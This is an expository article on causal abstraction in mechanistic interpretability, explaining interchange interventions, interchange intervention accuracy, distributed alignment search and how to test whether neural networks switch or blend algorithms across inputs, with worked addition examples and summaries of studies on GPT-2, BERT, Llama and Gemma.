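# Causal abstraction for neural networks that use different algorithms on different inputs

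## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network carries out a proposed algorithm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to recover human-readable computations from trained networks. Researchers write down an algorithm the network might follow and propose a place inside the network for each intermediate result. To test the proposal, they copy part of the network's internal state from one input into the processing of another, and compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

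The theory of causal abstraction concerns when a simple causal description of a system is faithful to a detailed one. Researchers have also applied it to weather patterns and human brains, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues recount in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Neural networks are more convenient to study because an experimenter can read and overwrite every value inside them exactly, but a person learns very little from reading those values one by one.

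Correct answers don't show which algorithm a network uses. Adding 4, 2 and 8 gives 14 whether you start with 4 + 2 or 2 + 8, so a network that always gives the right sum could be using either method, or neither. The usual interchange intervention test also assumes that the network uses the same algorithm on every input, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

### Causal models, interventions and alignments

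A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule (its mechanism) that computes its value from other variables. Input variables depend on nothing else in the model, nothing else depends on the output variables, and the rest are intermediate. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use addition as their running example. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10 without error. One algorithm for this task has an intermediate variable P and an output O:

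P = X + Y
O = P + Z

The high-level model is a causal model of the algorithm that the network is supposed to implement. The network is also a causal model, but a far larger one. Its variables are the activations of its neurons, and its weights determine the mechanisms. Because both are causal models, an experimenter can intervene on each in the same way and compare the results.

An intervention fixes a variable to some value and leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. On the input (4, 2, 8), the algorithm computes P = 6 and O = 14. If an intervention fixes P to 10, O becomes 18, because O is still P + 8. X and Y keep their values but no longer affect the result.

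Carrying an intervention over to the network requires an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a place in the network. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) define an alignment as assigning each high-level variable a set of low-level variables and a function that translates their values into a value of the high-level variable. Convention fixes the alignment for the inputs and the output. The token "4" in the prompt stands for the number 4, and the network's answer is the number it ranks highest. P has no such convention, so its alignment is a guess that the experiment has to support. The description omits neurons with no high-level counterpart.

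### One interchange intervention, worked through

Setting P to 10 is easy in the algorithm but harder in the network, because nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations would mean 10, and a made-up pattern might put the network into a state that no input ever produces. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the value from the network's run on a real input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats such interventions as a separate class for the same reason, suggesting that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that actually arise in the model.

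An interchange intervention uses a base, which is the input being processed, and a source, which is the input that the replacement value comes from. The operation is also called activation patching, and *Parasite Features* (2026) calls it source-to-base intervention. For example, the base could be (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7).

On the base, P = 4 + 2 = 6 and O = 6 + 8 = 14. On the source, P = 3 + 9 = 12 and O = 12 + 7 = 19. If we process the base again with P fixed to the source's value of 12, Z still comes from the base, so O = 12 + 8 = 20. Pîslar and colleagues present this example in an appendix, but they give 11 for the source's P, 18 for its output and 19 for the result of the swap, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the method.

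The experimenter then repeats the procedure on the network. She runs the network on the source and records the activations at the place aligned with P. Next she runs it on the base, replaces the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and runs the remaining layers. If the network outputs 20, it matches the algorithm's output under the same intervention.

One such success is weak evidence. Suppose the network instead adds Y and Z first, and the chosen place holds their sum. The swap then carries over 9 + 7 = 16, the network adds the base's 4, and the answer is again 20. The two algorithms agree whenever X and Z change by the same amount between base and source, and here both fall by one. The Stanford AI Lab's walk-through of the method uses the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), for which the two algorithms give different answers. The table gives the predicted answer on both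 base-source pairs for each of the seven contents of P that Pîslar and colleagues consider.

| What P holds | Base (4, 2, 8), source (3, 9, 7) | Base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 13 | 12 |
| Y | 21 | 11 |
| Z | 13 | 10 |
| X + Y | 20 | 14 |
| Y + Z | 20 | 12 |
| X + Z | 12 | 13 |
| X + Y + Z | 19 | 15 |

"X + Y first" and "Y + Z first" give the same prediction for 6.7 per cent of all pairs of inputs with numbers from 1 to 10, so a test on many pairs easily distinguishes them.

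Training a small classifier, called a probe, to read X + Y off the activations would be easier than running interchange interventions, but the probe's success would not show that the network computes its answer from X + Y. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a hand-built adder that has three hidden units. The first holds X + Y, the second holds Z, and the third holds the complete sum. The output depends only on the third. A probe finds X + Y in the first unit without error, yet that unit doesn't affect the output. If its 6 is replaced by 12 in the example above, the adder still outputs 14, whereas the high-level model gives 20.

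### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which network and high-level model give the same output. For a single variable P it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} \;=\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{P\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of base and source pairs $(b, s)$ in the test. $H_{P\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output on the base when P has the value it takes on the source, and $N_{P\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base when the place aligned with P has the state it takes on the source. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Recent work, such as *PLOT* (2026), still defines IIA as the fraction of evaluated base and source pairs on which the outputs agree. The addition task has 1,000 possible inputs and so a million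 ordered pairs. If the test swaps several variables at once, each from its own source, each additional source multiplies the number of combinations by 1,000. Experimenters usually test a sample.

If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. When the inputs differ, IIA is a stricter measure, and a network can have perfect accuracy on a task but imperfect IIA for a given algorithm.

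The score also depends on which pairs go into $D$. Geiger and colleagues make this explicit in *Causal Abstraction*, where they define IIA as an expectation over a probability distribution that the experimenter chooses. When X + Y is the same on base and source, the swap doesn't change the right answer, so a network can pass even if the aligned place has no effect on its output. This happens on 6.7 per cent of pairs in the addition task, so the baseline IIA is low. In a task with two equally common answers, an irrelevant place scores about 0.5, so a reported IIA of 0.6 is only about 0.1 above the baseline.

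What does a score of 1 license? If the two outputs agree for every base and every source, then every intervention on P has an equivalent intervention on the aligned place, as Geiger and colleagues argued in 2021. Two conclusions follow. The place encodes the value of P, and it plays the part in producing the output that P plays in the algorithm. Since P does not depend on Z, it also follows that any trace of Z at that place makes no difference to the output. Once every intermediate variable has a place that passes in this way, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network. The general condition, for a translation $\tau$ from network states to high-level values, is

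$$\tau\big(N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big) \;=\; H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

In words, if we intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, we get the same result as if we first translate the input and the intervention and then run the algorithm.

A perfect score does not show that the algorithm is the only correct description, or even an informative one. When Pîslar and colleagues let P stand for the complete sum X + Y + Z, they found an IIA of 1 at every layer of GPT-2 small, including early layers where the network had not yet added anything. This happens because the intervention transplants everything that determines the answer, so the answer changes to match. They call this the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps and so cannot fail the test.

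Geiger and colleagues found a subtler case in BERT, an older language model, on a task that depends on whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal"). A subspace in layer 9 reached an IIA of 1 for a variable that records this relation, but the subspace split almost perfectly into one representation for each of the two words. Intervening on it had exactly the effects expected of the relation, even though it stored the pair of words, from which later layers could work out the relation.

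### Distributed alignment search

All of this assumes that someone has already found where the network represents each variable. The 2021 experiments tried dozens of candidate locations for each variable, and each location was a whole vector of activations. Searching over groups of neurons would be more fine-grained, but it can miss real structure because a network may spread one quantity over many neurons and use each neuron for several quantities.

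Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). Replacing the base's first argument with the source's makes the algorithm output "true". In the network, the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base, and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source. Copying the first neuron's value from the source to the base gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The test fails even though the network keeps the two arguments separate, because they lie along directions at an angle to the neurons. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate equal to the first argument.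 Swapping that coordinate and rotating the result forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

In a large network nobody knows the angle. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The experimenter first chooses a layer and a number k of dimensions, and training then repeats the following steps over many pairs of inputs:

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and take the activations at the chosen layer from both runs.
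2. Rotate both sets of activations with the same matrix.
3. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base with the corresponding coordinates of the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back.
5. Let the rest of the network run on from there to an output.
6. Compare this output with that of the high-level model under the same interchange intervention, and adjust the rotation so as to reduce the difference.

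Steps 2 to 4 fit into one line. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations on base and source, each with n numbers, and let $R$ be a matrix with n rows and k columns of length one at right angles to each other. The new activations are

$$h' \;=\; h_b + R\,R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The product $R^{\top}h$ reads off the k coordinates that the swap concerns. The formula moves those coordinates from their base values to their source values and leaves every direction at right angles to them untouched. The training loss is

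$$\mathcal{L}(R) \;=\; \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{R,s}(b),\; H_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where $N_{R,s}(b)$ is the network's output after the swap, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the high-level model's answer. For the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7) that answer is 20, and training turns $R$ towards directions whose exchange makes the network say 20.

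Training changes only the rotation. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, so DAS looks for a variable in the existing network rather than training the network to have one. Restricting the map to rotations also matters, because a more flexible map would find alignments more easily, including for wrong algorithms.

DAS finds structure that a search over neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. They then tested an algorithm that first computes whether each pair is equal. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best group of neurons in their brute-force search reached 0.60, both measured on the data used to train the rotation. DAS also scales to much larger models if one learns only the k columns instead of the full rotation. *Arithmetic in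 the Wild* (2026) uses this low-rank form on the Llama family of language models.

### What one score leaves open

Pîslar and colleagues ran DAS on their adder with each of the seven models at each of the 12 layers, using up to 256 dimensions for P. Through layer 4 they could locate X, Y and Z separately, so the network had not begun to add. At layer 11 only the complete sum was left. In between, every model except the trivial one was partly accurate. Although its score was not perfect at these layers, P = X + Y did better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at Y can use X but not Z.

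The standard test pools all pairs of inputs under one algorithm and one alignment and reports their average, which is hard to interpret. An IIA of 0.7 is compatible with three situations that require different next steps. The hypothesis may be wrong but agree with the network on many pairs by coincidence, which happens most easily when there are few possible answers. The next step is then to find a new hypothesis. Alternatively, the hypothesis may be right but noisy, for example because the subspace that DAS found captures most but not all of P, and the failures are scattered across inputs without a pattern. This requires a better alignment. Or the hypothesis may be exactly right for some inputs and false for the others because the network treats them differently, in which case a second algorithm is needed alongside the first. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether to call an analysis with a score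 like this mostly successful or suspect that it is misleading altogether. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) seeks to separate the inputs a hypothesis interprets well from those it does not, instead of relying on a single global score.

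## What it means for a network to switch algorithms

A hypothesis that holds on some inputs and fails on others suggests that the network has a second algorithm, but other causes can produce the same pattern. A network switches between two algorithms when both compute the same function through different intermediate variables, and the input determines which algorithm's variable causes the network's output. The algorithm the network uses on an input is its strategy for that input, and the inputs that share a strategy form a cell.

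Suppose an adder computes X + Y first when X is at most 5 and Y + Z first when X is larger, and stores the partial sum in the same place either way. With the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6) from the earlier table, the output after the swap is 14, as "X + Y first" predicts. Raising X by 5 in both inputs gives the base (6, 3, 5) and the source (9, 5, 6). The stored partial sum on the source is now 5 + 6 = 11, and the network adds the base's X of 6 to get 17, whereas "X + Y first" predicts 19. "X + Y first" has an IIA of 1 over all pairs from the first cell, where X is at most 5. Its IIA is 0.084 over all pairs from the second cell, where X is larger, because the two algorithms agree on 8.4 per cent of those pairs. The average of the two is 0.54, which is far from the IIA in either cell.

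In symbols, let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the cells, $H^1$ and $H^2$ the algorithms assigned to them, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ their intermediate variables. Switching requires

$$N_{P_j\leftarrow s}(b) \;=\; H^{j}_{P_j\leftarrow s}(b)\qquad\text{for all } b, s \in \Delta_j,\quad j = 1, 2$$

and each algorithm must fail this test in the other's cell, at the place aligned with its own variable. Base and source come from the same cell because the two algorithms disagree about what a value copied between cells stands for.

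Any claim that a network switches algorithms must also include where in the network the switching applies. Y and Z stored side by side early in the network can be mistaken for their sum, even if the network never adds Y and Z first. The pair of words in BERT was mistaken for the relation between them in the same way.

Both algorithms must compute the same function. If they gave different answers, we could often tell from the outputs alone which one had run. A calculator that adds after a plus sign and subtracts after a minus sign doesn't switch algorithms in this sense, because any correct description of its task already includes that choice.

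### Four patterns that resemble switching

A network may run several mechanisms at once and weight their results. Suppose an adder performs both additions on every input and outputs the average of the two totals. Without an intervention, both totals are correct, so the output is too. But replacing only the value of X + Y on input (1, 3, 5) with its value on (4, 5, 6) raises one total from 9 to 14 and leaves the other at 9. The output is then 11.5, which neither algorithm predicts. If the weights vary with the input, X + Y can strongly affect the output on some inputs and barely affect it on others. Switching is the extreme case, in which one weight is 1 and the other is 0, so mixing and switching differ in degree.

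In language models, IIA can hide the fact that two mechanisms both contribute on every input. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and IIA looks only at the word with the highest one. If one mechanism adds 3 to its word's score and another adds 2 to a different word's, the first word gets the higher score, and a modest change in the weights reverses the result. IIA could then show two clean cells. To tell whether the network switches between the mechanisms or combines them, the experimenter has to look at the scores.

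A second possibility is that the network uses one algorithm but has reached different stages of it on different inputs at the tested layer. Imagine an adder that always starts with X + Y and finishes the full sum by layer 6 for small numbers and by layer 9 for large ones. At layer 7, a swap would reveal X + Y on large inputs but only the full sum on small ones. Tests at earlier layers would reveal X + Y on small inputs too, provided the experimenter also checks that the tested location holds the sum rather than X and Y separately. Pîslar and colleagues describe the causal models in their GPT-2 addition experiment as stages of a computation, although X + Y and Y + Z can't be successive stages of the same sum.

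An algorithm can also become simpler on some of its inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate a formula of the form (A and B) or C, which reduces to C when "A and B" is false. DAS found a place in the network that represented "A and B" almost perfectly, so one formula covers all the inputs. It also found a place that had an IIA of about 0.78 for the final answer, and most of the inputs on which it worked were ones where "A and B" was false. Taken alone, this second result could suggest that the network reads off C on those inputs and evaluates the full formula on the rest. Researchers can test this by copying a true value of "A and B" into an input where both "A and B" and C are false. If the answer becomes true, the network was using the full formula on that input.

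Finally, interchange interventions can fail on a group of inputs because the network answers incorrectly, not because it switches algorithms. Suppose an adder always computes X + Y first but gives incorrect answers whenever the total exceeds 25. Interventions fail on those inputs, which form a clearly defined group, but the adder has no second algorithm that gets them right. The bucketing method discards inputs that the network answers incorrectly. This removes most of the problem, but a swap can still produce a total that neither input had. For example, the adder correctly sums the base (2, 3, 10) to 15 and the source (9, 9, 1) to 19. Copying X + Y from the source to the base should give 28, which this adder gets wrong.

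### Evidence from language models

One place to look for a switch is in prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave two older language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" from its training or copy "Google" from the prompt. GPT-2 small preferred the copied word in 96 per cent of cases. Pythia did so less often, preferring the fact in 30 per cent.

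The researchers then translated the internal state at each layer into word scores. In GPT-2 small, the scores of both words rose together from layer to layer and reached about 15 at the end. Two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, accounted for almost 70 per cent of the total effect against copying. They mainly lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the factual word ranked first in about half of the prompts, up from 4 per cent.

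This is a mixture, because recall and copying both affect the scores on the same prompt. They also give different answers, so they don't compute the same function. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced most of the main findings but also found a flaw in the data. The prompts were supposed to concern only facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement, but for GPT-2 small this was true of just 5,179 of the 10,000. On the others, it is unclear whether the model had a correct answer to recall. The paper also found that heads were much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and that the copied word's score fell markedly when the second sentence became a question. The prompt's wording therefore changes the balance between the two mechanisms, which is a gradual form of dependence on the input.

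*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar blend in how models choose pronouns. The test texts introduce, say, a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. A model that binds each person to a pronoun should answer "they". One that repeats the latest pronoun answers "she", and one that follows the stereotype of the occupation answers "he". Using a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap, the researchers located all three mechanisms in each of six models, with IIAs from 0.60 to 1.00 at the best layers. Guessing among three pronouns would be right a third of the time, so the lowest of these scores are weak evidence.

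No single mechanism explained the models' behaviour, but a combination of all three accounted for 91 to 99.5 per cent of it. Trinley and colleagues fitted this combination to swaps of the whole internal state, so its success supports the view that the models blend the mechanisms, but doesn't show that the mechanisms occupy separate subspaces. Their checks suggest that only recency has its own subspace, since the subspaces for binding and stereotype behaved much alike. The three mechanisms give different pronouns on the texts that matter, so this case, too, lacks the common function that switching requires.

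Arithmetic comes closer, because every contribution should favour the same correct answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". They swapped activations between prompts to find the components responsible, then narrowed these to about 200 neurons in each of the later layers. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules of this kind.

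To test whether the rules matter, they switched off all the neurons that follow one rule and compared accuracy on 100 prompts to which the rule applies and 100 to which it doesn't. Accuracy usually fell further on the prompts to which it applies. The average drop was 29 per cent, from a starting accuracy of 95 per cent. The model could often answer correctly without any one rule because the other rules that apply to the same prompt still add to the correct answer's score.

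So the set of active rules depends on the input, but Llama doesn't switch between algorithms here. A rule that narrows the answer to between 150 and 180 leaves about thirty candidates, and only the sum of many rules picks out 158. One could call each combination of rules a strategy, but there might then be nearly as many strategies as prompts. The model's mistakes also fit a single mechanism and show no sign of a different method. In a comparison of 50 prompts it answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, the incorrect ones had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

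Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied the best candidate for a switch, a task on which three complete algorithms all give the correct answer. The prompt lists who loves what and then asks about one of the people. A positional mechanism stores the number of the relevant pair in the list and looks up the answer there. A lexical mechanism stores the name in the question and finds the word paired with it. In a reflexive mechanism, the model has already worked out which word is the answer and stores a pointer to that word. On an ordinary prompt the three agree, so the researchers built pairs of prompts on which an interchange intervention makes them disagree:

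| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the last word's internal state from source to base, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If that state holds "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it holds "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it holds a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the swap had no effect.

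Earlier studies used lists of only two or three pairs and found that the positional mechanism explains the model's behaviour. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of twenty groups, with three items in each. In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism accounted for almost all answers at the beginning and end of the list, but it correctly predicted only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other middle answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the model encoded the position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence in the middle. Of these two, the lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when it was the first. A model that reads from left to right can't attach a later word to an earlier one, so it can't find the first item by looking up a word that follows it. The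 same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* later recovered the division between edge and middle positions automatically.

A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie", so the researchers changed the source to make its answer "cod", a word that the base doesn't contain. If the copied state held the finished answer, the model should output "cod". It didn't, which is consistent with the state holding a pointer whose target is missing from the base. When they copied the state one layer later, after retrieval, the model did output "cod", which shows that it could output a word absent from the base.

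Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in one high-level model. The score of the candidate answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i \;=\; w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) \;+\; w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} \;+\; w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve around the positional group, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest towards the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group, by an amount that depends on where in the list that group is. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma's behaviour under intervention and compared the predicted probabilities with the real ones on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The combined model scored 0.95 on average. The positional mechanism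 alone, treated as exact, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

How much each term matters depends on which item in the group the question is about. For the first item, removing the reflexive term lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowers it only to 0.94. For the last item, removing the lexical term lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the reflexive term lowers it only to 0.92.

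All three terms in the formula contribute on every input, with no selector to choose among them. Their strength or sharpness varies, so the formula describes a mixture that comes close to switching at the ends of the list. The fit leaves some doubt about whether Gemma blends the mechanisms on each individual prompt, because the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 interventions for each combination of positions. If Gemma used only the positional mechanism on 60 prompts and only the lexical one on the other 90, the average could look like a blend. Two other results make this less likely. The lexical effect grows and the positional one shrinks when the groups they select are close together, which suggests that both are active at once. And as the researchers added more filler text between the groups, the lexical mechanism gradually lost influence while the positional one gained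 a little.

### One algorithm with a branch

A switch never requires two algorithms, because any pair of algorithms with a selector is also a single program with a branch, such as "If X is at most 5, add X and Y first; otherwise add Y and Z first." Pîslar and colleagues combine several causal models into one, and they note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, because one can always add useless steps. There is therefore no definite number of algorithms that a network "really" contains.

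Descriptions of a network can be compared by how well they predict the results of interventions and how many variables they need. For the adder that switches at X = 5, "X + Y first" needs one intermediate variable and predicts the results of 54 per cent of swaps within cells. A description with two partial sums and a selector needs three variables but predicts all of them, so the extra variables are justified. For an adder that always starts with X + Y, the second branch would be either wrong or never used, so the simpler description is better. By the same standard, the weighted sum is a good description of entity binding, since it comes close to the model's probabilities with three variables and no selector. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' baselines don't include a model that picks one mechanism per prompt, so nobody has compared such a model directly with the weighted sum.

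A description's complexity depends on its rules as well as its number of variables. For example, one could describe the switching adder with a single variable P that equals X + Y when X is at most 5 and Y + Z otherwise, and an output rule with the same branch. This description has fewer variables only because it moves the branch into the rules. The selector's complexity also counts. "X is at most 5" is a short rule, whereas a list that assigns each of the 1,000 inputs to an algorithm could fit almost any pattern of successes and failures.

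Experiments can also distinguish a strategy variable from a branch inside the rule for P. A strategy variable is a high-level variable whose value determines which algorithm processes the input. If the adder has one, some place in the network records the choice of algorithm, and changing that place alone should make the adder process (4, 2, 8) by adding Y and Z first, even though X is still 4. The answer would be 14 either way, so the experimenter would also have to swap the partial sum to see the change. A branch inside the rule for P doesn't imply that such a place exists.

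## Abstractions that hold on a subset of inputs

A partial abstraction is a high-level model that matches the network on a stated subset of inputs only. For a subset $S$ and a high-level variable P, this means

$$N_{P\leftarrow s}(b) \;=\; H_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\qquad\text{for all } b, s \in S$$

where both the base and the source come from $S$. In a network that switches algorithms, each algorithm meets this condition in its own cell. A partial abstraction is a weaker claim than switching, because it leaves open what happens on all other inputs. The network may use a different algorithm there, or the hypothesis may fail there for some other reason.

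### Why the subset must be a clique

Using an input as a source tests whether the location aligned with P stores the right value, and using it as a base tests whether the later layers use that value correctly. Every input in $S$ must pass both tests when paired with every other input in $S$.

Testing in only one direction can miss a false hypothesis. Take the formula (A and B) or C from the previous section, and suppose the hypothesis is that a certain place holds the final answer, when it holds only C. On the first input "A and B" is false and C is true, and on the second "A and B" is true and C is false. The right answer to both is "true", so the hypothesis predicts that the network will still output "true" after copying in either direction. Copying from the first input to the second gives "true or true", and the network outputs "true" as predicted. Copying from the second to the first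 gives "false or false", so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails.

Two inputs can each swap successfully with the same input but fail with each other, so chaining together pairs that work isn't enough either. A third input, on which "A and B" and C are both false, swaps successfully with the first in both directions, because "A and B" is false on both. If we replace the second input with one where "A and B" and C are both true, it also swaps successfully with the first, because C is true on both. But the new second input and the third fail with each other, because copying the false C from the third into the second leaves the answer at "true", whereas the hypothesis predicts "false".

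In the interchangeability graph, each node is an input, and an edge joins two inputs if interchange interventions between them succeed in both directions. If the high-level model has more than one intermediate variable, the interventions must succeed for every variable. Provided the network answers every input in $S$ correctly, the high-level model is a partial abstraction on $S$ exactly when $S$ is a clique, meaning that every two inputs in $S$ share an edge.

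A large clique may not match the set of inputs on which the network uses a single algorithm. For the adder that switches algorithms at X = 5, the largest clique in the graph for the hypothesis "X + Y first" contains 550 of the 1,000 inputs. These are the 500 inputs where X is at most 5 and 50 where X is larger but equal to Z. On (6, 3, 6), for example, the adder computes Y + Z = 9, which is also the value of X + Y, and the number it still has to add is 6 under either algorithm. The other 450 inputs split into cliques of at most 50.

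### Restricted interventions in the theory

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) treats the set of allowed interventions as part of a causal model, so an abstraction only has to be correct for those interventions. In one example, the low-level model describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. If velocity, height and mass are all 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81, and setting the mass to 2 doubles both. But an object with a mass of 2 can have any combination of energies, depending on its velocity and height, so the translation maps this intervention to no intervention, and the high-level model predicts no change. The two models conflict unless we allow only interventions that set velocity, height and mass together. With that restriction, the energy model is a useful abstraction.

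A partial abstraction restricts interventions in a similar way, since P may take only the values it has on inputs in $S$. It also restricts the inputs, which can make a match trivial. Beckers and Halpern point out that under an earlier definition of abstraction, which takes the probability of each input into account, any two causal models are equivalent if each has only one possible input and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. They therefore require the match to hold for every probability distribution over inputs. A partial abstraction drops this requirement. Any single input that the network answers correctly is a clique of one under any hypothesis, so how much a match supports the hypothesis depends on the size and variety of $S$.

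*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* includes this kind of restriction in its general definition. There, abstraction is always relative to a given set of queries, which can be interventions, so one could describe a partial abstraction as an abstraction for the queries that use only inputs from $S$. The paper defines abstraction in category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose, and treats "interchange abstraction" as a separate notion from the constructive abstraction defined earlier.

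### Searching for the largest clique

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, searched for subsets of inputs on which an abstraction of BERT holds. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers", but without "not", the second sentence entails the first. A simple algorithm for this task determines which of the two words is more general, then reverses the result if the sentence contains "not". Its only intermediate variable is the relation between the two words, which has two possible values.

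The researchers considered 36 places where BERT might store this relation: 12 layers above each of three tokens. With 2,678 examples in the dataset, testing every pair took about 7 million swaps at one place and would have taken about 260 million at all 36. They therefore tested random pairs at every place and ran the full set only at the most promising one, in layer 3. Then they removed poorly connected examples from the graph one by one until a clique remained. They found four separate cliques this way, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together cover 9 per cent of the dataset.

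Geiger and colleagues counted a clique only if at least one swap within it changed the answer. Without this rule, a place with no effect on the output would pass on all the examples that share a word relation, which make up half of the dataset. They also calculated that if a coin flip decided each edge, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth. Pure noise therefore can't explain the result, but the place might hold something correlated with the word relation instead. The largest clique contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, such as "flowers" in the example above, which the researchers took as a sign that the clique reflects a coherent area of meaning. They also noted that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, which a search at one place can't find.

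In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the same idea to longer sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread". For each variable and each place they tested, they took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, ran the swap on all 1 million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest clique with at least one swap that should change the answer. The variable with the best result was the relation between the two sentences' objects, including any adjectives (such as "bread" and "stale bread"). Its largest clique, at a place in layer 4 of BERT, had 383 examples, while those for the other variables had between 55 and 214. No clique had more than 25 examples in an LSTM, an older type of network, which answered only 46 per cent of test examples correctly.

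The tested variants of the best hypothesis, in which the variable depends on one more word or on one or two fewer, all had smaller cliques. This supports the original hypothesis, although the difference was sometimes small. Adding the noun of the first sentence's subject, for example, reduced the clique from 383 examples to 372, which is weak evidence about which of the two variables BERT computes.

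A clique is also a very strict standard. One of 383 examples requires 146,306 successful swaps, and a single failure between two examples excludes one of them. Neither paper estimates how much this matters, but suppose a hypothesis is right for all 1,000 inputs and one swap in a hundred fails at random. Its IIA would be 0.99, yet the largest clique would almost certainly contain fewer than 240 inputs. A hypothesis that produces a clique of 383 could therefore hold on many more inputs, and the clique's size alone doesn't show whether the missing inputs use a different algorithm or were excluded by a few random failures. Finding the largest clique in a big graph is also computationally intractable, so a greedy search may miss larger ones.

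### The bucketing method

*Bucketing the Good Apples* replaces the perfect clique with a nearly perfect one, and adds a way of describing which inputs belong to it. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment with DAS or any other search. If its IIA is close to 1, the hypothesis may already be good enough, and if it is at the level of chance, the alignment probably tells us nothing. The next two steps are for the scores in between.
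3. Run interchange interventions in both directions between all pairs in a sample of inputs, draw the interchangeability graph, and divide it into cells.
4. Train a classifier that predicts the cell of an input from its features, and test it on inputs that were not in the graph.

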